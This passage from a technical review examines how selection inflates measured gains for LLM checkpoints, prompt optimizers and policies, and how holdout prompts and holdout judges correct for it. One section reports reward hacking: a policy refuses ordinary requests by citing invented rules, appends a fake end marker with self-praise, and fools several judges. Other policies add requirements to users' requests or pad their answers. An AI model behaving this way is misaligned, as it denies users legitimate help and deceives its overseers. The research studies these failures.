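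To check the correction, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top model's score from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, it reduced the average overestimate of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21. On the real leaderboard, which had 173 entries, it lowered the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This 0.9-point drop is larger than 7 of the 13 rises in the leading score during 2025.

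Unlike checkpoints from a training run, leaderboard entries mostly come from separate teams. The proof also assumes a fixed set of models and independent tasks. Choosing among data mixtures planned in advance comes close to meeting these conditions, so the correction should carry over. That is an inference, as is applying the correction to checkpoints from one run.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also tests an equivalent of replication. The method takes a shortlist of prompts or programs from a finished search and a separate pool of test items. It repeatedly splits the pool, uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them, and averages the results. In tests with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned version beat the default.

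But their default weights are nearly equal. A prompt with 70% accuracy gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 60%, so the result is close to the shortlist's average performance. A developer who will deploy only the top candidate should make the weights rise much more steeply with accuracy, although the proof doesn't cover a rule that picks only the top candidate.

Evidence for correcting results with an empirical prior is mixed. Hu and Tang used a prior from a separate pilot to predict how much self-improvement loops overstate the gain from the first change they accept. The prediction was right on average but not in each setting, so the prior is more useful for adjusting gains downward across a whole programme of experiments than for correcting one result.

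Conditional likelihood, Tweedie's formula with a fitted curve, FDR inverse quantile transformation, model averaging and the unbiased two-stage estimator may transfer to preference gains because the same mathematics applies in both settings. A z-score from 500 prompts behaves much like one from 500 people. No one has tested whether the true effects of training changes resemble genetic effects closely enough for the methods to rank in the same order as they do in genetics.

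### Where the corrections fail

All these methods assume that a candidate's error averages zero before selection. A judge's persistent error violates this assumption, and collecting more prompts makes the corrections less relevant. In the running example, a policy trained to 1.84 nats gains 2.42 points on the judge's score, but its true gain is 1.51. With one response per policy to each of 500 prompts, the standard error is about 0.09 and the z-score is 27. Conditional likelihood with a threshold of 1.96 would leave the gain at 2.42, including all 0.91 points of inflation. The benchmark test by Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues couldn't have detected this problem on the benchmarks that use a judge, since the same judge scored both halves.

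Treating single responses as the variants doesn't avoid the difficulty. When scores aren't in units of standard error, Tweedie's formula multiplies the slope by the error variance, and repeated scoring reveals only the part of that variance due to noise that changes with each scoring. New prompts don't reveal the persistent error either, unless people or a second judge score the responses.

The corrections also fail when later candidates depend on earlier results. If a developer edits the winning prompt and tests the new version on the same items, the winner's score is already too high. Unless chance raises the edit's score equally, the error in the difference between the two scores no longer averages zero, and a better edit may score lower than the original. The mix of true effects also changes. In Hu and Tang's runs, most proposals after the first were harmful, so a prior fitted to first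 proposals would be too optimistic about later ones. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees apply only after the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed.

The most common obstacle to using these corrections in preference training is having too few candidates. A developer with six checkpoints from one run can't fit a histogram of effects and has far fewer than 30 independent findings. Resampling the prompts still gives a rough correction for luck in the evaluation set, and a prior set by hand from earlier runs can add some shrinkage. Otherwise the developer has to score the chosen checkpoint on new prompts. Geneticists likewise prefer to retest their findings on new people when they can recruit enough of them.

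## Scoring on prompts that played no part in selection

A chosen checkpoint scores too high partly because it got lucky on the prompts used to choose it, and that luck doesn't carry over to new prompts. Scoring the checkpoint again on holdout prompts removes this part of the inflation, but not any caused by the judge's recurring errors. Holding prompts out leaves fewer for choosing the checkpoint, and a small holdout set gives a noisy estimate.

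### Twenty equally good checkpoints

Suppose a run saves 20 checkpoints that all have a true win rate of 50% against a fixed opponent, and the developer scores each one on its own 500 prompts. Single verdicts have a standard deviation of 50 points, so each measured win rate has a standard error of 50/√500 = 2.24 points. The highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so a developer who reports it will report about 54%, an excess of 4.2 points. The excess would be 2.6 points with five checkpoints and 5.6 with a hundred. Halving it takes four times as many prompts per checkpoint.

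Most developers score every checkpoint on the same prompts, which reduces the excess because luck that all 20 checkpoints share can't change which one wins. If the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of ρ, then:

inflation = k(20) · standard error · √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.8, the excess falls from 4.2 points to 1.9. The shared luck still affects the winner's score, but it is as likely to lower the score as to raise it, so it adds noise but no bias. Scoring the reference policy on the same prompts also removes some of that noise from the measured gain.

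### A selection model with a shared error

The checkpoint example involves a single choice. Hu and Tang study what happens when a procedure selects again and again on the same items. In their loops, a language model writes four new versions of its own instruction in each round. The loop scores them on a selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. Their model of each rewrite is:

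measured effect = true effect + shared error + own error

The four measured effects share an error because each is calculated by subtracting the same score for the current instruction. If that instruction scored too low by chance on the selection set, every rewrite looks better than it is. In the runs, the rewrites' own errors made up about 44–60% of the error variance, and the shared error made up the rest.

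On a fresh selection set, the shared error averages zero and doesn't affect which rewrite comes first, so the top rewrite's expected inflation follows the normal model's formula:

(1 − r) · k(4) · √(s² + e²), with r = s²/(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the true effects and e is the standard deviation of the rewrites' own errors. Typical values from their runs are a spread of 7 points and an error variance of 0.15 per item, half of it shared. These give an inflation of 4.9 points with 16 selection items and 0.4 with 256.

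The shared error affects whether the loop adopts the winner. A rewrite is more likely to beat the current instruction when that instruction scored below its true quality by chance, so the shared error is positive on average among adopted rewrites. Their measured gains are therefore more inflated than the formula predicts.

Hu and Tang tested the formula by choosing rewrites on one part of a large item set and scoring them on the rest. The predicted ratio of true to measured advantage was off by 0.06 on average, or 0.03 when they replaced the normal distribution with the observed spread of effects. With 16 items, the winner's true advantage over the average rewrite was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting.

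### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang fixed the design and hypotheses of their main experiment in a dated plan before the first run. They used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). In each of four model–task settings, they tested nine combinations of acceptance rule and selection-set size, running each combination eight times. Each run lasted 20 rounds and reused the same selection set throughout, as most such systems do.

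True accuracy was measured on 600 items that played no part in selection. The rewriting model was also given examples of its mistakes from a separate pool, so a larger selection set changed only the scoring. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for greedy acceptance, which adopts any winner with a positive measured effect.

| Setting | Excess of final score, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
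|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above true accuracy with 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. The reduction in this gap was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Banking77 also had the most misleading result. With 16 items, its selection score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell slightly.

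A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks. Measuring proposals more accurately can't help much when few of them are improvements.

### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

Since most later rewrites were harmful, it seems sensible to demand stronger evidence before adopting one. If the errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the winner only when its measured effect exceeds

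−(average true effect) · (error variance) / (variance of true effects)

In a pilot on TREC, later rewrites by the smaller model had an average effect of −9.4 points, with a spread of 7.1. With an error variance of 0.15 per item, the threshold is 17.5 points for 16 items, so the model has to answer at least three more items correctly for a rewrite to pass. For 256 items, the threshold falls to 1.1 points.

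Hu and Tang found that a rule calibrated this way, with an allowance for the shared error, worked well for isolated decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better. But over whole runs with 16 reused items, the calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind greedy acceptance (standard error 1.1). Another rule, which chose a rewrite on half the items and confirmed it on the other half, finished 1.6 points behind (standard error 1.2). A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC, where the two models missed gains of 7 and 12 points because the test adopted almost no rewrites.

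A likely explanation is what the paper calls lock-in. Later rewrites have to beat a winner whose score on the reused items is already too high, so greedy acceptance has a hidden threshold. This fits the data for 16 items, where adoptions that replaced an earlier winner were inflated by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 in the model for fresh items.

Drawing new selection items in every round would remove the hidden threshold, but when Hu and Tang tried it, the true gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3, and the loop adopted twice as many rewrites. They tested only one setting with three runs, so this is weak evidence against using new items in general.

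### Two prompt optimizers

The same inflation appeared in two existing tools. GEPA improves an instruction by analyzing its failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with newer Qwen models, giving GEPA a budget of 1,000 evaluations, and compared the gain in validation score with the gain on the 600 held-out items.

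| Optimizer and task | Measured gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Measured gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

More validation items made the measured gain more accurate in both tools, but only MIPROv2 found better instructions with them. Its candidates were nearly the same in both cases, so the larger set could only improve the choice. GEPA has to divide its budget between testing more candidates and testing each one more thoroughly. By 2,250 evaluations, it had accumulated 91 candidates with 16 items and only 9 with 256, and the wider search apparently made up for the poorer measurements. (GEPA's published gains come from separate test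 sets, so they don't include this inflation.)

Measured gains are especially misleading when there is little room to improve. On TREC, a loop with 16 items that started from an instruction that already worked well showed a measured gain of 14.8 points, while true accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

### Scoring the start and the end on unused items

Since the acceptance rules didn't help, Hu and Tang recommend keeping the loop unchanged and measuring its result separately. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on items the loop had not used for selection. With 64 items, this takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score its candidates. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate of the gain, in points.

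| Estimate | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the selection items | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| The same, with each adopted gain shrunk | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 unused items | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, the selection score overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. Shrinkage, using reliabilities estimated from the loop's own data, reduced this to 0.7 points, but it corrected too much on some tasks and too little on others. It relies on differences between rewrites in the same round, so it can't detect error that those rewrites share. Scoring on unused items avoids this problem, and its average error was zero. However, an error of 5.7 points is nearly as large as the average true gain in these runs, 6.2 points.

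An unbiased holdout score can be less accurate than a biased selection score. With 256 selection items, the ordinary selection score had a smaller typical error than the score on 128 unused items, because its remaining bias was smaller than the noise in the holdout score.

These experiments edit instructions and leave the model's weights unchanged, so only some of the results should carry over to preference training. Choosing among noisy scores inflates the winner's score in the same way for checkpoints, and scoring on unused prompts has the same advantage. The size of the inflation will probably differ. Neighbouring checkpoints are more alike than rewritten instructions, and developers usually evaluate them on hundreds of prompts. Both differences reduce the inflation, but using a noisy judge instead of the answer keys in these experiments would increase it. Lock-in should occur only when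 a developer builds on the winner and tests the next version on the same prompts.

### Repeated splitting and its target

A developer with a shortlist and a single pool of unused items can use those items for both the final choice and the estimate. SIREN, the repeated-splitting method of Zhang and colleagues from the previous section, is designed for this. An item can affect the result through the candidates' weights or through their scores, and SIREN's bootstrap accounts for both when it calculates the margin of error. This works only if the weights change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, 95% intervals contained the right value 93.7% to 96.0% of the time with smooth weights, but only 89.8% of the time when each split took its top candidate.

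SIREN's estimate applies to a rule that picks a candidate at random according to its nearly equal default weights, not to the top candidate that a developer would deploy. This difference explains most of SIREN's apparent advantage. On mathematics questions with a random prompt search, Zhang and colleagues used the performance of SIREN's own weighted rule as the reference value. The highest raw score exceeded it by 3.1 points on average, while SIREN's average error was almost zero. When they compared each method with its own target on new data, the average errors were 0.22 points for the highest raw score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both correctly identified whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. SIREN is therefore useful for evaluating a shortlist as a whole, but it doesn't replace a holdout score for the chosen candidate.

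Choosing among training runs also raises the question of what the score should measure. Suppose runs of the same recipe differ in true win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points because of their random seeds. Even with perfect measurement, the best of five runs is 2.3 points better than the recipe's average. Testing the chosen run on new prompts gives the right score for that run, which is what its users care about. A developer who wants to know the recipe's average has to train more runs.

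### Correcting the winner without new prompts

When no unused prompts are left, the winner's score can be corrected using its margin over the runner-up. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals for the best of several options. The winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's, so if the errors are independent and normal, its distribution is a normal curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The corrected estimate is the true value for which the observed score would be the median of this truncated curve.

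In the checkpoint example with separate prompts, if the winner scores 54% and the runner-up 53%, the corrected win rate is 51.2%. If the runner-up had scored 50%, the correction would be only 0.1 points, because the winner is then less likely to have won by luck. The method resembles the conditional likelihood that geneticists use, with the runner-up's score as the threshold.

Confidence intervals from the truncated curve can be too wide to be useful when scores are close. For scores of 54% and 53%, the 95% interval runs from about 35% to 58%, compared with 50% to 58% for the ordinary interval. Andrews and colleagues therefore developed a hybrid method, which finds a range wide enough to hold for all the checkpoints at once and keeps the corrected interval within it. With 20 checkpoints and a typical setting, the lower limit can't fall below about 46%.

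The hybrid method has a weaker guarantee in exchange. Its intervals have the stated coverage on average over the possible winners, but not for each winner separately (*Infer-and-widen, or not?*, 2024). They also never quite shrink to the ordinary intervals, even when the winner is obvious (*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, 2024). The method requires approximately normal estimates with known or estimable correlations. Neither requirement is a serious obstacle with a few dozen checkpoints and several hundred prompts, since the correlations can be estimated from the per-prompt scores.

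### When a correction is worth its cost

Removing bias usually adds noise, so the best method depends on what the developer needs. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish three quantities: how far the winner's score exceeds its own true value, how far that score exceeds the true value of the best option, and regret, the true quality lost by choosing the wrong option. The first equals the second plus regret. Inflation from checkpoint selection corresponds to the first, but a developer who only has to pick a checkpoint cares about regret.

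Choosing by the raw score on all the data gave the lowest regret throughout their simulations. For an unbiased estimate when the options were close, they recommend cross-fitting, which means choosing on one half of the data and scoring on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. When the options were far apart, the raw score needed no correction. They also ran simulations calibrated to a commercial testing platform where 82% of variations had no effect, which may resemble a set of late checkpoints. In these simulations, shrinkage had the smallest squared error with few options, but bootstrap corrections overtook it as the number of options grew.

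With two checkpoints and independent errors, the typical error of the winner's raw score is exactly one standard error, however far apart the checkpoints are. The score is biased upward, but it also varies less than an ordinary score, and the two effects cancel. Holding out half the prompts for scoring removes the bias but raises the typical error to 1.41 standard errors.

When the checkpoints are equally good, splitting the prompts and reporting the raw score have the same typical error at six checkpoints. With 20, the raw score's typical error is 1.94 standard errors, so splitting is clearly better. If the checkpoints share their prompts and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, splitting reduces the typical error only with more than 70 checkpoints. A developer with fewer may still want a holdout, because selection bias, unlike the holdout's unbiased error, doesn't average out over many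 projects.

Splitting the prompts between selection and scoring makes the choice of checkpoint only slightly worse. Suppose two checkpoints differ by 2 points in true win rate. If each is tested on its own set of 500 prompts, the developer picks the worse one 26% of the time. With 250 prompts each, this rises to 33%, and the average loss in true win rate rises from 0.53 to 0.65 points.

Scoring a selected policy on held-out prompts can show that it is worse than expected, but doesn't make it better. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, make this criticism of methods that correct only the evaluation. They study rules for assigning treatments to people and choose each rule partly for its chance of passing the later test. Their test reweights outcomes collected under the old rule, so a rule that differs greatly from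 the old one is hard to evaluate. A developer who reweights logged user feedback would have the same difficulty, but one who can sample new responses from each policy would not.

### How a holdout wears out

Holdout prompts become part of selection once their results influence a decision. If a developer tries five equally good recipes, scores each one's final policy on a separate set of 500 holdout prompts, and reports the best win rate, that win rate will be 2.6 points too high on average.

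Building on earlier results can inflate a measured gain more than choosing once. If a developer tests 20 small edits that have no true effect, each measured with a standard error of 0.5 points, picking the best one inflates the gain by 0.9 points. If the developer instead keeps every edit that scores above zero, and each edit affects different prompts, about ten edits survive and their measured gains add up to 4 points. Hu and Tang's loops show a similar accumulation. With 16 items, the current instruction's score was inflated by 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 in the last ten. With 256 items, the inflation rose from zero to 1.7 points.

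Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a procedure called Thresholdout for reusing a holdout. The analyst never sees the holdout data. For each question, the procedure compares the average on the training data with the average on the holdout. If the two differ by no more than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. The procedure stops when the budget runs out.

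Only checks that detect overfitting therefore use up some of the holdout. For checkpoint selection, the selection prompts would play the role of the training data. The added noise makes the procedure unattractive with only a few hundred prompts. A simpler precaution is to divide the holdout in advance, use one part for checks during development, and score the final policy once on the other.

### How many prompts to hold out

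The right size depends on how much the per-prompt difference between the final and starting policies varies. For a 95% margin of error:

holdout size = (2 · SD / margin)²

where SD is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The selection prompts can supply an estimate of it. The errors that Hu and Tang report for different numbers of unused items imply an SD of about 42 points. In a direct comparison of two policies, a win rate near 50% has an SD of 50.

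| Margin (points) | Items for an accuracy gain, SD 42 | Prompts for a win rate, SD 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 71 | 100 |
| ±5 | 282 | 400 |
| ±3 | 784 | 1,111 |
| ±2 | 1,764 | 2,500 |

To have an 80% chance of detecting the smallest gain that matters, the developer should set the margin at 0.7 times that gain. For a gain of 5 accuracy points, this takes about 580 items.

In the running example, scoring one response per policy on each prompt gives an SD of 2, so a margin of ±0.2 on the judge's gain of 2.42 requires 400 prompts. Scoring four responses per policy on each prompt would halve the SD and reduce the number of prompts to 100, provided the gain is about the same on every prompt. If the gain varies between prompts, only more prompts will average out that variation.

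Before setting prompts aside, the developer should compare the holdout's standard error, SD/√(holdout size), with the inflation it is meant to remove. In the earlier example, the inflation was 1.9 points for twenty checkpoints scored on 500 common prompts. A win rate measured on a holdout of 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 points, so using it would replace a small bias with a much larger random error. The developer would do better to correct the selection score by resampling the prompts, or to wait until a larger holdout is available.

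Holdout prompts should also differ from the selection prompts in content. Hu and Tang separated their sets by item number, but a later check found 12 held-out TREC questions whose exact text also appeared elsewhere in the pool. Removing them didn't change the conclusions, but if a preference dataset has many near-identical prompts, the holdout score could still include much of the luck from selection.

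## Scoring with a judge that played no part in training

A judge that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too, so changing the prompts doesn't remove the error. Scoring with a holdout judge, which played no part in training or selection, removes errors that only the training judge makes. Errors that both judges make stay in the score, and finding them requires human ratings or some other measure of true quality.

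### What a second judge removes

Write J₁ = Q + E₁ for the training judge's score of a response and J₂ = Q + E₂ for the holdout judge's score, on the same scale. Let c be the covariance of the two errors among responses to the same prompt, and assume that neither error depends on quality. If a procedure selects on J₁ alone, the normal model gives the holdout judge's gain by regression:

holdout gain = [Cov(J₁, J₂) / Var(J₁)] · measured gain = [(Var(Q) + c) / Var(J₁)] · measured gain

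The true gain is Var(Q)/Var(J₁) times the measured gain, so the holdout judge still overstates it by

remaining inflation = [c / Var(J₁)] · measured gain

In the running example, Var(J₁) is 2. With c = 0.3, the winners of best-of-16 get these scores:

| Who scores the winners | Average gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, original score | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| Training judge, scoring again | 2.00 | 0.75 |
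| Holdout judge | 1.62 | 0.37 |
| People, if their ratings are unbiased | 1.25 | 0 |

Changing judges removes the fresh noise and half of the persistent error. For a policy trained with a KL penalty, the fresh noise has already averaged out, so the divisor is the variance of the judge's mean score, 1.6. The policy trained to a KL divergence of 1.84 nats gains 2.42 by the training judge's scores and 1.97 by the holdout judge's, while its true gain is 1.51.

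The holdout judge's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula. A very noisy judge with c = 0 would still give an average of 1.25, though it would have to score more responses to match the precision of a less noisy one. Accuracy helps indirectly by limiting c, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If the holdout judge's persistent error has a variance of 0.1, c is at most √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.245.

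A panel of holdout judges reduces noise and protects against an unlucky choice of a single judge, but it doesn't reduce this bias. The panel's covariance with the training judge is the average of its members' covariances, so five judges with c = 0.3 also give 1.62.

Nor can c be estimated from the agreement between judges. Scoring the same responses with both judges gives a covariance of 1.3, which could be 1.0 from quality and 0.3 from shared error, or all 1.3 from quality. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) repeats its evaluation with GPT-4.1 in place of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finds the same training method in first place, and concludes that the gains are robust to the choice of judge. This check rules out an error specific to one judge, but not an error that both share.

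### Fabricated refusals that scored well with three judges

The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how badly a holdout judge can fail. Their gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of these scored responses to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. Some of these judges gave a score directly. Others were trained first to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then to match its scores through reinforcement learning.

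Judges with and without reasoning agreed with the gold judge about equally well on ordinary responses. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 0.89.

The researchers then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The training judges that didn't reason gave inflated scores. Most policies earned the maximum of 9 from them, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

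With the reasoning judges, the gold judge did not expose the fabricated refusals described earlier. Like the training judges, it gave them very high scores. The gold scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. The researchers read 100 outputs from the Llama policy and found the same strategy throughout. When a user asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, citing an invented rule against writing essays on personal habits. It also wrote a marker suggesting that its response had ended, followed by praise for the refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target this pattern, but it still gave the refusals high scores.

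The refusals also scored well with an outside judge. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The benchmark has its own prompts and uses comparisons instead of scores, so a developer could easily have taken this result as independent confirmation. But the policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not match the Llama policy.

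A second Llama policy, trained against a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. It had learned to add requirements to the user's request, ones that its own response met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real.

The training judges may have inherited the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without that reasoning to imitate, the resulting policies' gold scores fell in the usual way. Inherited weaknesses can't be the whole explanation, because judges that imitated shorter reasoning also produced policies with lower gold scores. GPT-4.1 supplied none of the labels, but it comes from the same company as the gold judge. A developer choosing a holdout judge should therefore find out whose labels and outputs the training judge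 learned from, as well as who released it.

### How much inflation carries over to other judges

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* allows a rough measurement of the carry-over. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy stayed near 20%. The true gain was about zero, so any rise in the share of wrong answers a judge accepted was inflation.

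| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rise, relative to the training judge's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 35% |

Using judges from other families avoided 40% to 65% of the rise, while using larger judges from the same family avoided at most 23%. Accepting an answer only if the Qwen, Gemma and Llama judges all accepted it still let through 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's answer cut false acceptances from 72% to about 1%. This method requires a task that the judge can solve, and few open-ended requests have a single answer.

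Judges that follow the same instructions can also share errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions with a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

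The panel of three models preferred the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the starting model on 86% of prompts when it judged with the criteria, but it preferred the starting model on 78% when asked about quality without them. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, so a policy could score well by adding material. A holdout judge that reuses the training judge's instructions will miss this kind of inflation, even if the two models have nothing else in common.

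The measured gain is sometimes larger with an outside judge. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to improve the prompts of an agent built on GPT-5.4, with smaller OpenAI models judging its citations. On 12 held-out tasks, the gain on a 0-to-1 scale was 0.069 when scored by these models and 0.129 when scored by Claude Opus 4.8.

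Twelve tasks are too few to show that there was any gain. If they vary as much as the study's full set of 500 held-out tasks, each average has a margin of error of about ±0.18. The larger figure is still plausible, because an inaccurate judge can miss real improvements. In a human check of 45 citations, the OpenAI relevance judge disagreed with the annotator ten times, and each time it gave less credit than the annotator did. Selection was also mild, with only seven candidate prompts including the original. So the study is weak evidence about what happens when a policy trains against a judge for a thousand steps.

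### How far errors correlate across model families

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from the other in 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had also labelled. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39 across all pairs of judges, 0.44 for judges from the same family and 0.39 for judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs of judges were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On RewardBench, a set of preference comparisons, the average was 0.44. None of the nine judges is a current model, so the figures may differ for today's judges.

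With a correlation of 0.39, nine judges provide about as much information as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges cannot raise this above 2.6. The best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel's majority vote on every dataset.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, and found that family made more difference. They read verdicts from the models' internal activations, and errors correlated at 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Even so, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% for pairs within a family to 8.9% for pairs across families, and with another way of reading the activations it rose slightly.

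Their formula explains why. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation (ρ) of 0.36, both will accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but having the second judge accept only 15% of false claims reduces it to 8.1%. A more accurate judge from a related family can therefore be a better check than a less accurate one from an unrelated family.

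Accuracy and independence partly conflict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Some biases are also nearly universal. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 judges from 21 families on pairs in which the answer that looks better is worse. The judges agreed with people 46% of the time, which is below chance, although their median agreement on easy pairs was 89%. Appearance and quality seldom conflict this sharply in ordinary responses, but a policy trained against a judge may learn to write many responses in which they do.

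These correlations give only a rough idea of c, because the studies count right and wrong verdicts on separate items, whereas c describes errors in scoring several responses to one prompt. If the holdout judge's errors have a variance of 1, like the training judge's in the running example, then c equals the correlation between the two judges' errors. A correlation of 0.26 would put the holdout score for best-of-16 at 1.57, and 0.44 would put it at 1.80.

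### Judges that favour related models

Judges may also prefer text from models in their own family. This is hard to measure, because that text may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by keeping the candidate fixed and comparing judges. In 9,312 judgments involving four open-weight families, candidates got an average of 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from the others. The advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

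Self-preference persists even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check. When an output failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if they had written it. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote across five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

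The effect varies in both size and direction. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges placed their own answers 1.22 ranks higher on average than other judges did. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of three judges favoured their own model family, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, and the third marked its own down by 2.8.

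A judge's constant preference for a model family cancels out of a measured gain, because the trained policy and the reference policy belong to the same family and get the same bonus. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) relies on this. It scores the policy every 20 steps with the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, ignores the size of the gap between their scores, and checks only whether the two curves diverge.

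The preference doesn't cancel when a developer compares the policy with another company's model, and it may not cancel if training makes the policy's text more like the judge's own. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favoured text that was more predictable to them, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. A policy trained against one family's judge could therefore drift towards phrasing that is predictable to the whole family, and a second judge from that family would favour that phrasing too.

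### Why new training data may not make a judge independent

A developer could try to create a holdout judge by fitting a second reward model to new preference labels. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* explains why this can fail. In its straight-line example, the decision is a number t between 0 and 1, and the true outcome rises steadily from 0 to 1 as t goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen values of t fits a line through the origin and gets a slope of (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. The line explains 96% of the variation in outcomes, but its highest prediction is 0.995, at t = 1, where the true outcome is 0.

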